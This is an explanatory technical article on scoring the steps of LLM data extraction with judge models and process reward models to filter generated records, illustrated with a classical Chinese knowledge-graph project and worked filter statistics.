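# Scoring Extraction Steps with an LLM Judge to Filter Generated Data

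## How records are extracted in steps and then filtered

Extraction is the task of turning free text into structured records with fixed fields. A historian may want a table of who served which ruler, a chemist the temperature and yield of every reaction in a thousand articles, and an accounts department the vendor, date and total of each invoice. Software cannot sort, count or compare these facts until someone moves them from sentences into rows. People long did this by hand, or with pattern-matching rules that worked poorly on unfamiliar wording. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, now do much of the work, often with little or no training for the specific task.

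To extract records with an LLM, a user gives it the text and a schema, which lists the fields each record must have and the type of value each field takes, such as a date or a number. Many LLM services have a structured output mode that forces the reply to follow the schema. The records are usually written in JSON, a plain-text format that pairs each field name with a value. One common kind of record is the triple, which holds two entities and the relation between them, such as (Cao Cao, child, Cao Pi). Thousands of triples form a knowledge graph, a network that a program can search.

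The model that produces the records is called the generator. It makes mistakes, and there are usually far too many records for people to check, so a second model, called the judge, scores them and a program keeps only those that score well enough. The judge may be an ordinary LLM with grading instructions or a model trained specially for grading.

### One sentence in five steps

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Graph-Retrieval Augmented Generation Based on Historical Text Knowledge Graphs*, built a knowledge graph of historical figures from four early Chinese histories totalling about 116,000 sentences. Their generator extracts triples from a sentence in five steps, which the researchers modelled on how human annotators paraphrase and reorganise an old text before they label it.

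One of their example sentences concerns Zhang Yi, a strategist of the fourth century BC. He was a native of the state of Wei who became chancellor of its rival Qin. In English the sentence runs roughly: in the first year of King Min, Qin sent Zhang Yi to meet the chief ministers of the feudal lords at Niesang. The five steps turn it into this:

| Step | Output, in English |
|---|---|
| 1. Translation into modern language | In the first year of King Min, the state of Qin sent Zhang Yi to meet the chief ministers of the various states at Niesang. |
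| 2. Entities | Zhang Yi (person); Qin (social group); Niesang (place) |
| 3. Semantic links | Zhang Yi is Qin's envoy and represents it at the meeting, so he belongs to Qin. The meeting took place at Niesang. |
| 4. Relation pattern | (person, belongs to group, social group); (person, visits, place) |
| 5. Final triples | (Zhang Yi: person, belongs to group, Qin: social group); (Zhang Yi: person, visits, Niesang: place) |

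The two triples in the last row are the finished output. The rows above show the working, which helps a checker because each row is an extraction step, a part of producing the record that someone can check separately. The main inference is in the third step. The sentence doesn't state that Zhang Yi belonged to Qin, but the generator infers it from Qin having sent him. A triple that put him in Wei would match his birthplace but would still be a wrong extraction, because nothing in this sentence supports it.

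The output also omits the date, the king and the ministers, although the instructions allow "time" and "official position" as entity types. The omission is not a mistake under the task's rules, because the instructions also call for as few triples as possible, as precise as possible, and only in approved patterns.

Spelling out the steps seems to help the generator, though the gain varies. Yang and colleagues compared two kinds of prompt on Xunzi-Qwen2-7B, a model with extra training on classical Chinese. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of extracted triples that are correct with the share of correct triples that the model found. On the four histories, F1 was 0.49 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.60 with the five steps. On a separate set from one of the histories, it rose only from 0.53 to 0.55. The best generator in the study, a larger model of the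 same family, reached 0.68, which still leaves many triples wrong or missing.

### Why a model does the checking

Two annotators labelled 5,000 passages for the Chinese histories project. For the rest, the researchers used two versions of the same model, Xunzi-Qwen1.5-14B. One extracted the triples, and the other, trained to grade, gave each of the five steps up to two points. About 70% of the output scored above 6 out of 10, and the researchers kept the records that scored 8 to 10 as their core collection.

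Human checking is even less practical in larger projects. *Self Driving Datasets* (Jones, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes Starling, a system that searches 22.5 million biomedical papers and extracts facts such as whether a drug crosses from the blood into the brain. It produced about 6.3 million records that passed its judge, at a cost of under one cent each. At one minute per record, checking them all would take one person about fifty working years. The judge applies five criteria, including whether the main value matches the source and whether the supporting passage contains the claim, and rejects any record that fails one of them.

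Checking generated data now costs more than generating it. In *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs*, bin Javaid, Ben Hicham and colleagues (2026) spent $8.63 extracting 5,563 experiments on breaking down PET, the plastic in drinks bottles, from 1,026 articles.

A language model can score records that another model extracted, or records that it extracted itself. In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, Goh and Mueller (2026) say that companies widely use this kind of self-assessment because it finds enough errors to be useful, though they acknowledge that it seems questionable in concept. Goh and Mueller work for Cleanlab, whose scoring method the paper presents, so they have an interest in showing that it works. Anyone with a sample of human labels can check whether it does on their own data.

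### What a rule can check and what needs a judge

A few lines of code can catch some errors without an LLM judge, such as malformed JSON, a missing field, or a word where a number should be. These rule checks take almost no compute and give the same result every time.

Rules can also check some of a record's content, as well as its format. In the running example, a program could confirm that the name Niesang occurs in the source sentence, that "place" is an approved entity type and that (person, visits, place) is an approved pattern. In the PET data, a reaction's yield cannot exceed its conversion, the share of the plastic that reacted. A one-line rule found that 28 of 1,423 records broke this limit.

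Suppose the generator had written (Zhang Yi: person, belongs to group, the feudal lords: social group). Both names occur in the sentence, the types are legal, and the pattern is on the list, but the triple is false. No rule of this kind can detect the error, because that requires understanding what the sentence means, including who sent whom.

Goh and Mueller give an example from business. An invoice text records a payment of $1,530.00 for an invoice dated February 12, 2024. The extracted record is correctly structured but gives the date as 2024-02-31 and the amount as 1530.50. A calendar rule would catch the impossible date, but the amount looks normal unless someone compares it with the invoice.

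Evidence from 2026 suggests that well-formed output often contains wrong values, though the exact rate depends considerably on how strict the scoring is. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, some commercial and some free to download. GPT-5.4 produced output that fitted the schema 99% of the time, but about 80% of its values were correct across all sources, and it got every value right in fewer than half of the records. On plain text, the best model got 83.0% of values right. The scoring is strict and gives "United States" zero where the answer key has "American". Human editing gave a similar result for *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), a dataset of outputs that follow a schema. Annotators reviewed 100 drafts, all of which fitted their schemas by construction, and changed 272 of the 858 values (31.7%).

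The PET study shows that a judge's objections are not a count of errors either. Every output was valid JSON. The judge compared each record with its source paper. It accepted 67.5% of the final 3,942 records as written, proposed corrections to 30.5% and rejected 2%. People reviewed 120 corrections that the judge had proposed on a set of test papers. They found that 59 fixed a real error, 57 swapped one acceptable value for another, such as a synonym for a chemical's name, and 4 were mistakes. If the full dataset resembles the test papers, a good part of the third that the judge did not accept as written was already correct.

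The real errors there were hard to handle with rules. Chemists tend to state the mass of each ingredient once, in a methods paragraph, and then list variations as ratios in a table of results. The generator often carried the ratio over correctly but got the absolute mass wrong, producing plausible numbers that didn't match any actual experiment. As a result, many of the judge's corrections were to catalyst mass (508) and solvent mass (327).

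Rule checks are still needed. In *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of extraction from PDF documents, every leading model tested failed to produce any valid output for a financial reporting schema with 369 fields. In another domain of the same test, 90% of outputs were valid but only 12.5% passed on content. These are different failures, and *LLMStructBench* (2026) likewise argues for measuring fit to the schema separately from correctness of meaning. It makes sense to run the rule checks first, since they take almost no compute, and to use the judge only on outputs that pass them.

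### The four outcomes of a filter

A record is either valid or wrong, and the filter either keeps it or discards it, so there are four possible outcomes. In this invented example, a generator has produced 100 records, of which people would call 80 valid.

| | Filter keeps it | Filter discards it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Record is valid** | Correct accept: 72 | False reject: 8 | 80 |
| **Record is wrong** | False accept: 6 | Correct reject: 14 | 20 |
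| **Total** | 78 | 22 | 100 |

Five rates describe this table. The base rate is the share of records that are valid before filtering (80%). The accept rate for valid items is the share of valid records that the filter keeps (72 of 80, or 90%). The accept rate for wrong items is the share of wrong records that the filter keeps (6 of 20, or 30%). The keep rate is the share of all records that the filter keeps (78%). The precision of the kept set is the share of kept records that are valid (72 of 78, or about 92%), which is the accuracy of the data that later users receive.

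Statisticians have older names for some of these. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses "sensitivity" for the accept rate for valid items and "specificity" for the share of wrong items that the judge marks as wrong, which is 70% here. The false-accept rate is easy to confuse with the share of wrong records among those kept. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) defines the false-accept rate as a share of the items that should have failed, which gives 30% in the invented table. The share of wrong records among those kept is 6 of 78, or under 8%, so sellers of filters will prefer to quote it.

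The keep rate follows from the other rates by a formula that *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) sets out for judges in general:

keep rate = (accept rate for valid items × base rate) + (accept rate for wrong items × (1 − base rate))

With the numbers above, the keep rate is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78. The keep rate alone is a poor guide to quality because a good generator with a strict judge can have the same keep rate as a bad generator with a lax judge.

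Precision depends just as heavily on the base rate. If only 40 of the generator's 100 records are valid on a harder text, the same judge still accepts 90% of the valid records and 30% of the wrong ones, so it keeps 36 valid records and 18 wrong ones. Precision drops from 92% to 67%.

Real projects seldom have all five numbers. *DKL* (2026), a study of how to teach language models new knowledge, used an LLM judge to filter question-and-answer pairs about two books. The judge rated each pair from 1 to 10, and only pairs rated 10 were kept. This removed about 71% of the pairs that people had marked as ill-formed, so the accept rate for bad items was about 29%. For the first book, the filter kept 313 of 425 pairs, a keep rate of 74%. The number of good pairs it removed depends on the base rate. Assuming the 29% holds for this book, the formula implies that the judge accepted about 85% of the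 sound pairs if 80% of all pairs were sound, or about 79% if 90% were.

Records that the generator failed to produce do not appear in the table, even as false rejects, because the filter never received them. As bin Javaid and colleagues say, their judge checks accuracy and cannot catch experiments that the generator missed. A filtered dataset can therefore have high precision and still cover only half of what the sources contain.

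### Three questions about any judge

All of these rates are meaningful only if the judge's verdicts are reliable. People who test judges check whether a judge gives the same verdict on repeated runs, whether it agrees with people, and whether its scores mean what they appear to mean. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), an open-source testing library, has similar tests for stability under repeated sampling, grading accuracy and calibration.

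Consistency across repeated runs is the easiest property to test and the least informative, since a judge that accepted every record would be perfectly consistent. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call this consistency necessary but insufficient. Among 21 judges, they found two that gave nearly the same verdicts every time but favoured answers because of their position on the page.

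Agreement with people is harder to inflate, but a judge that accepts everything can still score well on it. In the invented table, such a judge would match the human verdict on 80 of 100 records. The judge used for filtering matches it on 86, only six points more. Researchers therefore prefer Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce.

When a judge gives a score and not just a verdict, the last question is whether the score can be read as a probability. Goh and Mueller's method gave the faulty invoice record 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, which doesn't necessarily mean the record has an 18% chance of being right. They avoid calling their scores "confidence" because readers associate that word with calibration, the match between a stated probability and the observed share of correct answers. They aim only to rank the likely errors lowest. A good ranking is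 enough for a team that plans to reread the lowest-scoring 5% of its documents, but a team that keeps everything above 0.9 and expects nine records in ten to be right needs calibrated scores.

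## What a step score measures

Before asking whether a judge's score is accurate, a user has to know what the score is about. A step score is the number or pass/fail verdict that a judge gives to one extraction step, and the same kind of number can stand for at least five things:

| What the score stands for | Question for the judge |
|---|---|
| Correctness given the source | Does the source text support this step? |
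| Correctness given the earlier steps | Does this step follow from the ones before it? |
| Usefulness | Does this step contribute to the final record? |
| Chance of success | How likely is a correct final record from here? |
| Completeness | Has the step left out anything it should contain? |

Much of the research on step scores concerns mathematics, where models also work in steps and developers train process reward models, which are judges that score each step. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) sorts the criteria in this literature into four groups. Groundedness and validity roughly match the first two rows of the table, and utility covers both usefulness and chance of success. The fourth, coherence, means that everything a step relies on has already appeared. None of the four covers the kind of completeness that matters for extraction. A mathematical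 solution that soundly reaches its answer has left out nothing important, but a flawless triple can still omit facts that the sentence contains.

### Five readings of the Zhang Yi sentence

In the sentence about Zhang Yi, Qin sends him to meet the chief ministers at Niesang. Suppose the generator mistranslates it in the first step and writes that Wei sent him. The original sentence is still in the prompt, so the generator may still finish with (Zhang Yi, belongs to group, Qin). That triple is correct given the source, but it contradicts the translation. If the generator relies on its translation, it will produce (Zhang Yi, belongs to group, Wei), which follows from the earlier steps but is false. A judge that compares the last step only with the earlier ones would accept the false triple and reject the true one.

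Some definitions combine the two kinds of correctness. *VersaPRM* (2025), a process reward model for several subjects, scores whether a step is both correct and follows from the previous steps. It isn't obvious what score the Qin triple should get under that definition.

The entity list in the real output is correct but incomplete because it omits King Min, the ministers and the date. A judge scoring completeness would mark the list down for these omissions, even though it would get full marks for correctness and neither final triple needed the missing items.

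A step can be true and follow from earlier steps without being useful. If the generator noted in the third step that the ministers came from several states, the note would be true and would follow from the translation, but neither triple depends on it. Usefulness can also mean how well the finished data serves later users, and data can serve them well even when a record is wrong. *MMKG-R1* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a knowledge graph with the wrong profit for a company but the right revenue. A question about the profit may still get the right answer, because the correct revenue figure leads the search program to the original image, where the profit is printed, but a question about which company made that profit may fail.

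*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the problem and the steps so far. By this definition, the mistranslation might score 0.4, because the generator sometimes recovers from it. It would score higher with a better generator, which would recover more often. Developers usually estimate these probabilities by having a model finish the work several times from a given step (Monte Carlo labels). *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that a wrong step then gets a high score whenever the model corrects itself later.

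Which of these a judge has learned matters in practice. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained judges on labels from three sources, then tested how well they could pick the best of eight solutions and how well they could find the first wrong step in a solution.

| Source of the training labels | Correct answers when picking from eight | Score for finding the first wrong step |
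|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| An LLM's verdict on each step | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human verdicts on each step | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The order is reversed between the two tests. The differences are small in the first test and large in the second, and the judge trained on human labels had less than a third as much training data as the other two. One reason for the reversal is that right answers often follow from wrong steps. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark in which such cases reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems.

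In a comparison of published results for judges tested on more than one criterion, how well a judge assessed groundedness was only weakly related to how well it assessed validity. A team that has tested how well its judge checks triples against the source therefore can't assume that the judge also detects when one step doesn't follow from another.

### Errors carried over from earlier steps

It is unclear how to score the steps that follow a mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats their correctness as ill-defined because they inherit the error. It instead labels the whole sequence up to each step, so every label after the first mistake is also wrong. This is reasonable for a proof but too strict for extraction. A judge can always compare a triple with the source sentence, and the Qin triple is true even if the translation is wrong.

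Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, distinguish a native error, which is a mistake made in the step itself, from an accumulation error, which is a sound step that depends on a wrong one. In their method, a model first lists each step's premises, the earlier steps it depends on. The model then checks each step for native errors, looking at no earlier steps except its premises. Finally, a program follows the links between steps and marks every sound step with a wrong premise as an accumulation error.

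GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B identified far more accumulation errors when they used premises than when they saw the whole solution so far. On grade-school problems that a model had answered wrongly, GPT-4o's detection rate rose from 13% to 45% and Llama's from 12% to 58%, though Llama's accuracy on correct steps fell from 97% to 89%. Both models date from 2024, and the reference labels came from another model. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and found 5 problems.

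The method would label the Wei triple from the mistranslated sentence an accumulation error, which is what a user wants. It would probably give (Zhang Yi, visits, Niesang) the same label even though that triple is true, because the translation counts as a single premise and that premise is wrong. The method assesses the reasoning behind a triple, which can be bad even when the triple is true.

How much that matters depends on what happens to the steps. If a project stores only the triples, a wrong translation that leads to a true triple does no harm. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that valid steps matter most when people use the steps themselves, for example in teaching or debugging. The Chinese histories project stored only triples in its graph, but its generators learned from 5,000 worked examples with all five steps written out. A bad translation in those examples would teach the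 generators to translate badly.

### How the Chinese histories project scored its steps

In the scoring system that Yang and colleagues designed, each of the five steps starts with 2 points and loses points for faults:

| Step | Deductions |
|---|---|
| 1. Translation | 1 for errors; 2 if it is unrelated to the original |
| 2. Entities | 1 for an entity absent from the original; 1 for incomplete entity information |
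| 3. Semantic links | 1 for content inconsistent with the original meaning; 2 for errors of fact |
| 4. Relation pattern | 1 each for a duplicated pattern, a meaningless relation and an unapproved pattern |
| 5. Final triples | 1 each for incomplete triples, an incorrect extraction, an element absent from the original and an unapproved pattern |

These rules combine several of the meanings above. Most deductions concern correctness given the source, two concern completeness, and a few lines of code could check some of the others, such as the use of an unapproved pattern. No deduction is specifically for a step that doesn't follow from the previous one. In the last step, the deduction is one point for an incorrect triple, the same as for a missing one.

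In one of their scored examples, the source sentence says that King Wu married a woman of Wei and made her queen, but had no children. The generator inferred that the king felt favourably towards Wei and produced the triple (King Wu, positive attitude, Wei). The first two steps received full marks. The other three lost a point each because the text doesn't mention the king's attitude, so the total was 7 out of 10.

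This record would miss the project's cutoff of 8 because it lost three points for a single bad inference that appeared in three successive steps. If the first four steps had been sound and an equally false triple had appeared only in the fifth, the rules would require deducting only one point, and the record would pass with 9. The total depends on how early the mistake was made as well as on whether the triple is false.

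Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a large general-purpose model, scored 500 samples under these rules, and people validated the results. The smaller Xunzi-Qwen1.5-14B then scored the full collection. The researchers describe records with 8 or 9 points as missing some triples but accurate enough overall.

The paper omits most of what a reader needs to judge the filter. It doesn't report the keep rate at the cutoff of 8, which can't exceed the 70% or so that scored above 6. It also doesn't report how many of the 500 scores people corrected, how often the smaller scorer agrees with human annotators, or what share of the kept triples is true. Yang and colleagues take the distribution of scores as evidence that the filter is reliable, but a lax judge would also produce many high scores.

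The scorer and the generator are also both versions of Xunzi-Qwen1.5-14B. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, from the same wider family, wrote the worked examples for the generators and did the first round of scoring. If these models misread a classical phrase in the same way, the scorer is unlikely to mark the error down.

### Sequential steps and parallel criteria

Other projects don't score the intermediate steps. Starling, the biomedical system described earlier, applies five criteria to the finished record. This avoids the triple penalty in the King Wu example, because the judge compares the record with the source and no criterion uses another's output as input. But when a record fails, it is harder to tell where the generator went wrong.

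Parallel criteria can still count one fault twice if they overlap. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *FaithMed* when they wrote pass/fail criteria for medical reasoning. They began with 26 criteria and had a model score 300 worked answers on all of them. They then merged criteria whose results correlated above 0.70, removed those that nearly every answer or almost no answer met, and rewrote those that seldom applied, which left 15.

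Their judge applies these criteria to sequential steps where they fit. For instance, it assesses a search step on whether the search finds relevant evidence, and an answering step on whether the model reviewed its conclusion. They then used the scores to train models. A small model averaged 47.8% on seven medical tests when each step received its own score, and 41.5% when one score covered the whole attempt. A larger model averaged 61.2% and 56.8%, respectively. These results come from training, not filtering, but they suggest that a single score discards useful information about where the faults are.

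### Completeness and relevance in knowledge graphs

A generator can fail by adding information that isn't in the source or by omitting information that is. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?*, scored these failures separately. They had seven models build knowledge graphs from 17 research articles on children's mental well-being, about 3,200 sentences. The work had three stages: extracting triples, splitting compound entities such as "perinatal, child, and family variables" into parts, and linking specific entities to broader concepts, which they call abstraction.

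GPT-4.1 scored every stage from 0 to 5 on three scales. For the extraction stage, accuracy asks whether the triples reflect the sentence exactly. Comprehensiveness asks whether they cover all the distinct facts in it, and relevance asks whether they are free of anything the sentence doesn't support. These are some of the extraction scores:

| Model | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
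| GPT-5.4 | 4.83 | 4.95 | 4.96 |
| GPT-4o | 4.41 | 4.62 | 4.97 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 3.98 | 4.28 | 4.91 |

Relevance hardly varies between the models. GPT-4o invents as little as GPT-5.4 does, but it produces fewer triples and misses more of the content. A filter that scored only relevance would rate the two equally. Llama sometimes produced malformed JSON, and its figures also reflect the triples lost as a result.

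The scales are less distinct in the later stages. For splitting, accuracy and comprehensiveness never differ by more than 0.01 for any model, so the second score adds almost no information. In the abstraction stage, GPT-5.4 created broader concepts for only 135 entities, left 10,973 alone and scored 3.12 for accuracy. Llama created them for 7,570 entities and scored 3.79, the highest of the seven models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the judge tends to favour abstraction, so the score partly reflects how often a model abstracts, not only how well it does so.

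For splitting, they gave every model the same entities, taken from GPT-5.4's output, so that a model's earlier mistakes wouldn't lower its score. For abstraction, each model continued from its own splitting results, as it would in real use. The splitting scores are therefore better for comparing models, while the abstraction scores are closer to what a user would get.

Five experts checked GPT-4.1's scores for the extraction stage, and their ratings matched the model's exactly 81% of the time when the three scales are pooled. Agreement was only 67% for accuracy, the scale that matters most for false triples. The experts disagreed with the model on 78 of the 235 accuracy ratings, compared with 34 of 235 for relevance and 21 of 235 for comprehensiveness.

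Wu and colleagues use a stricter scheme in training. An extraction earns 1 if it contains no material error and covers the central content of its source, and 0 otherwise. This prevents a generator from scoring well by saying very little, but a score of 0 doesn't show which requirement the extraction missed.

### Turning step scores into one number

A filter keeps or discards whole records, so it needs a rule for combining each record's step scores. The following three records are invented, with each step scored out of 2, as in the Chinese histories project.

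In record A, the first four steps have no errors, but the last produces only (Zhang Yi, belongs to group, the feudal lords). That step loses one point because the triple is false and another because the visit to Niesang is missing. In record B, the generator translates a neighbouring sentence by mistake, then extracts both triples correctly from the right sentence. Record C contains nothing false but omits an entity and a triple. In the table, every rule except the sum uses scores rescaled from 0 to 1.

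| | A: false triple | B: wrong translation | C: omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step scores | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 1, 2, 2, 1 |
| Sum (out of 10) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Mean | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Last step only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| All steps must score at least 1 of 2 | Fail | Fail | Pass |

With a cutoff of 8 out of 10, the sum keeps all three records, including record A, whose only triple is false, because high scores on four steps offset the low score on the most important step. The mean has the same weakness. The minimum, the product and the all-must-pass rule reject record A, but they also reject record B, whose triples are both true. Of these rules, only the last-step score separates record A from the other two.

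*AdaRubric* (2026) scores agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several actions. It combines scores with a weighted mean by default, and recommends the minimum for safety-critical tasks in which any failed step is disqualifying. It also offers the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores. Taking the root corrects for the number of steps. If every step scores 0.95, the product is 0.77 for five steps and 0.60 for ten, but the geometric mean is 0.95 in both cases.

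Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, measured how much this choice matters by keeping the step scores fixed and changing only the rule for combining them. The task was to select one of 32 solutions to a mathematics problem. With scores from one Qwen judge, the product and the geometric mean selected different solutions for 121 of 500 grade-school problems and 216 of 500 competition problems. The share of correct answers barely changed, because the two solutions often reached the same result. Comparisons that count only final answers can therefore make the rules look more alike than they are. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), for example, the last-step score and the product gave average accuracies within about one percentage point of each other for each of four generators.

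The best rule for combining step scores depends on what they mean. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues argue that the product or minimum suits scores for the correctness of each step. They recommend the last score when the scores forecast success, since it already takes the whole solution into account and multiplying overlapping forecasts makes little sense. Their experiments supported this. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found the mean slightly better than the minimum in its tests but adopted the minimum on the grounds that one error invalidates a proof. One error does not necessarily invalidate an extraction, as record B shows.

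The cutoff can matter as much as the rule for combining scores. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), a study of models that operate computer screens, compared multiplying two scores, with a cutoff of 0.5, to averaging them, with a cutoff of 0.8. The results were identical on every measure. With two scores, the average can't reach 0.8 if either score is below 0.6, so averaging works almost like an all-must-pass rule. With five scores, the average can reach 0.8 even if one score is zero, which is how record A passes.

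A gate avoids this by making one step compulsory. *StructReward* (2026), a method for training models that reason about images, multiplies the credit for intermediate steps by the correctness of the final answer, so a wrong answer can earn at most 0.10, for correct formatting, however good the steps were. A filter has no answer key, so it would have to use the judge's score for the final triples. For the Chinese histories, the rule could require 2 out of 2 on the last step as well as a total of 8. This would keep record B and reject A. It would also reject C, so a project that tolerates omissions should score falsehood and incompleteness separately in that step.

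A step score covers all the triples extracted from a sentence. If a sentence yields six triples and one is false, the filter must keep or discard all six, unless the judge scores each triple separately.

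## How reward models and LLM graders produce the scores

A language model normally produces text, so developers need a way to get a score out of it. There are three common designs.

| Design | What it learns from | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-trained reward model | Pairs of outputs, with the better one marked | One number for a whole output, with no fixed range |
| Process reward model | A label on each step | A number from 0 to 1 for each step |
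| Prompted grader | No special training, only a rubric in the prompt | Usually a written analysis, then a score on the rubric's scale |

### Learning from pairs

To train a reward model on preferences, a developer first has annotators read a source sentence with two candidate records and mark the better one. The developer then replaces an existing language model's output layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number, the reward.

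The training formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. It converts the difference between two rewards into a probability that record A is better than record B:

P(A is better than B) = σ(reward of A − reward of B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice:

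loss = −log σ(reward of chosen record − reward of rejected record)

Suppose the model gives a reward of 2.0 to a record with both Zhang Yi triples and 0.5 to a record that omits the visit to Niesang. The difference is 1.5, which gives a probability of about 0.82 that the complete record is better. The loss is 0.20 if the annotator also preferred the complete record and 1.70 if the annotator preferred the shorter one. In the second case, training moves the two rewards towards the opposite order.

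The loss depends only on the difference between the two records' rewards. Adding 10 to every reward would leave it unchanged, so a reward of zero has no fixed meaning. The pairs also don't show whether either record is good enough to keep, because one is preferred even when both contain false triples. A reward model trained on pairs is therefore better suited to choosing the best of several records for the same sentence than to deciding whether to keep a single record.

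Annotators also make mistakes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) attributes errors in preference data to fatigue, subjectivity and ambiguous tasks. *CleanRM* (2026) adjusts the loss to compensate for mistakes in feedback that marks single outputs as good or bad. If annotators wrongly mark 10% of good records as bad and 20% of bad records as good, the corrected loss for a record marked good is 1.14 times its usual loss as a good record minus 0.14 times its usual loss as a bad one. Averaged over the annotators' mistakes, the corrected loss equals the loss from perfect marks. The correction is exact only if the two error rates are right, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* warns that estimating such rates can be brittle.

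### A number at the end of every step

A process reward model also has a new output layer, but the developer reads a score from it at several points in the text. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team read it at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each step. For the Zhang Yi extraction, this would give five scores, one for each step from the translation to the final triples.

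A step's score depends only on the text up to that point. This is useful for scoring steps during generation, but it is a limitation for a finished record, because the translation's score cannot reflect the triples that come after it.

If the label *y* is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, training usually minimises the cross-entropy between the label and the model's score *r*:

loss = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

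A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the step is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. For fractional labels, the Qwen team instead used the squared error, (r − y)². With a label of 0.375, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.28.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* puts a placeholder after each step and trains the model to predict one of two new tokens there, one for "right" and one for "wrong". This method was chosen because it stays closer to the next-word prediction the model first learned, which puts less of its general understanding of language at risk.

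Many training sets mark only the first wrong step, which avoids the problem of scoring the steps after it. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes the usual aim as maximizing the probability of that position. If a model gives the first three steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 of being correct, the probability that the first error is in the third step is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. The negative logarithm of that product is the sum of the cross-entropies for the three steps, so maximizing the probability is the same as minimizing ordinary cross-entropy over the steps up to and including the first error. The Qwen team also removed the steps after the first error from their training data.

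### Asking a model for a grade

A prompted grader needs no training. *G-Eval* (2023), an early and influential example, has three parts: a prompt that states the task and the criteria, a list of evaluation steps that the model writes for itself, and a formula that computes the score from the probabilities of the possible answers.

Newer graders often follow a more detailed procedure. *WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to grade the actions of a model that operates websites. For each action, o4-mini analyses recent screenshots, restates the action in plain language and judges whether it helps with the task. It then proposes three alternatives, predicts their results and gives the action a whole-number score from 0 to 10. A 0 means an irreversible error or certain failure, a 5 means a partly correct or suboptimal action, and a 10 means a clearly helpful action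 that no alternative beats. The score combines correctness with usefulness, so a correct but roundabout action loses points.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues use pass/fail criteria, and a program combines the results for each step into one number, so the LLM judge doesn't have to give a single grade. Several groups of criteria can apply to the same step. For example, a step that follows a successful search must also appraise and apply the evidence found.

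When a grader writes "7", it has usually given some probability to 6 and 8 as well. Many services let users see these probabilities, and a program can use them to calculate an average:

score = sum over all possible scores of (score × its probability)

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives an example on a scale from 0 to 100. If the judge assigns 60% probability to a score of 30 and 40% to a score of 40, the average is 34, while the most likely score is 30.

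The average can separate records that have the same most likely score. Suppose a grader on a five-point scale gives one triple a 55% chance of a 4 and a 45% chance of a 5, and another triple a 55% chance of a 4 and a 45% chance of a 1. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.45 and 2.65. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the same argument in general form.

A yes/no verdict can be treated the same way. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the different tokens that can express "yes", does the same for "no", and divides the "yes" total by the sum of the two totals. If "yes" has 0.60 and "no" has 0.20, the score is 0.75. A bare "yes" discards most of this information, because it looks the same at 0.51 as at 0.99. The method depends on which token probabilities the provider reveals, and the commercial service examined in the paper shows only the 20 most likely tokens.

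*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares the average score with the most likely score. Four models judged pairs of answers for which the human preference was known, and the average matched that preference more often in 92 of 120 comparisons. Much of the difference came from ties. When Llama 3.1 8B scored answers one at a time from 1 to 9 without writing an analysis, both answers had the same most likely score in 35% of the pairs in one test set. In those ties, the average was higher for the right answer 69% of the time.

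They also found that writing an analysis first often made the scores worse. These are Llama's results on the same test set:

| | Analysis, then score | Score only |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely score | 69.6% | 72.2% |
| Average score | 72.7% | 79.3% |

Wang and colleagues explain that writing an analysis before scoring commits the model to one line of reasoning, so nearly all the probability falls on the score that matches it. Averaging over the possible scores then adds little information.

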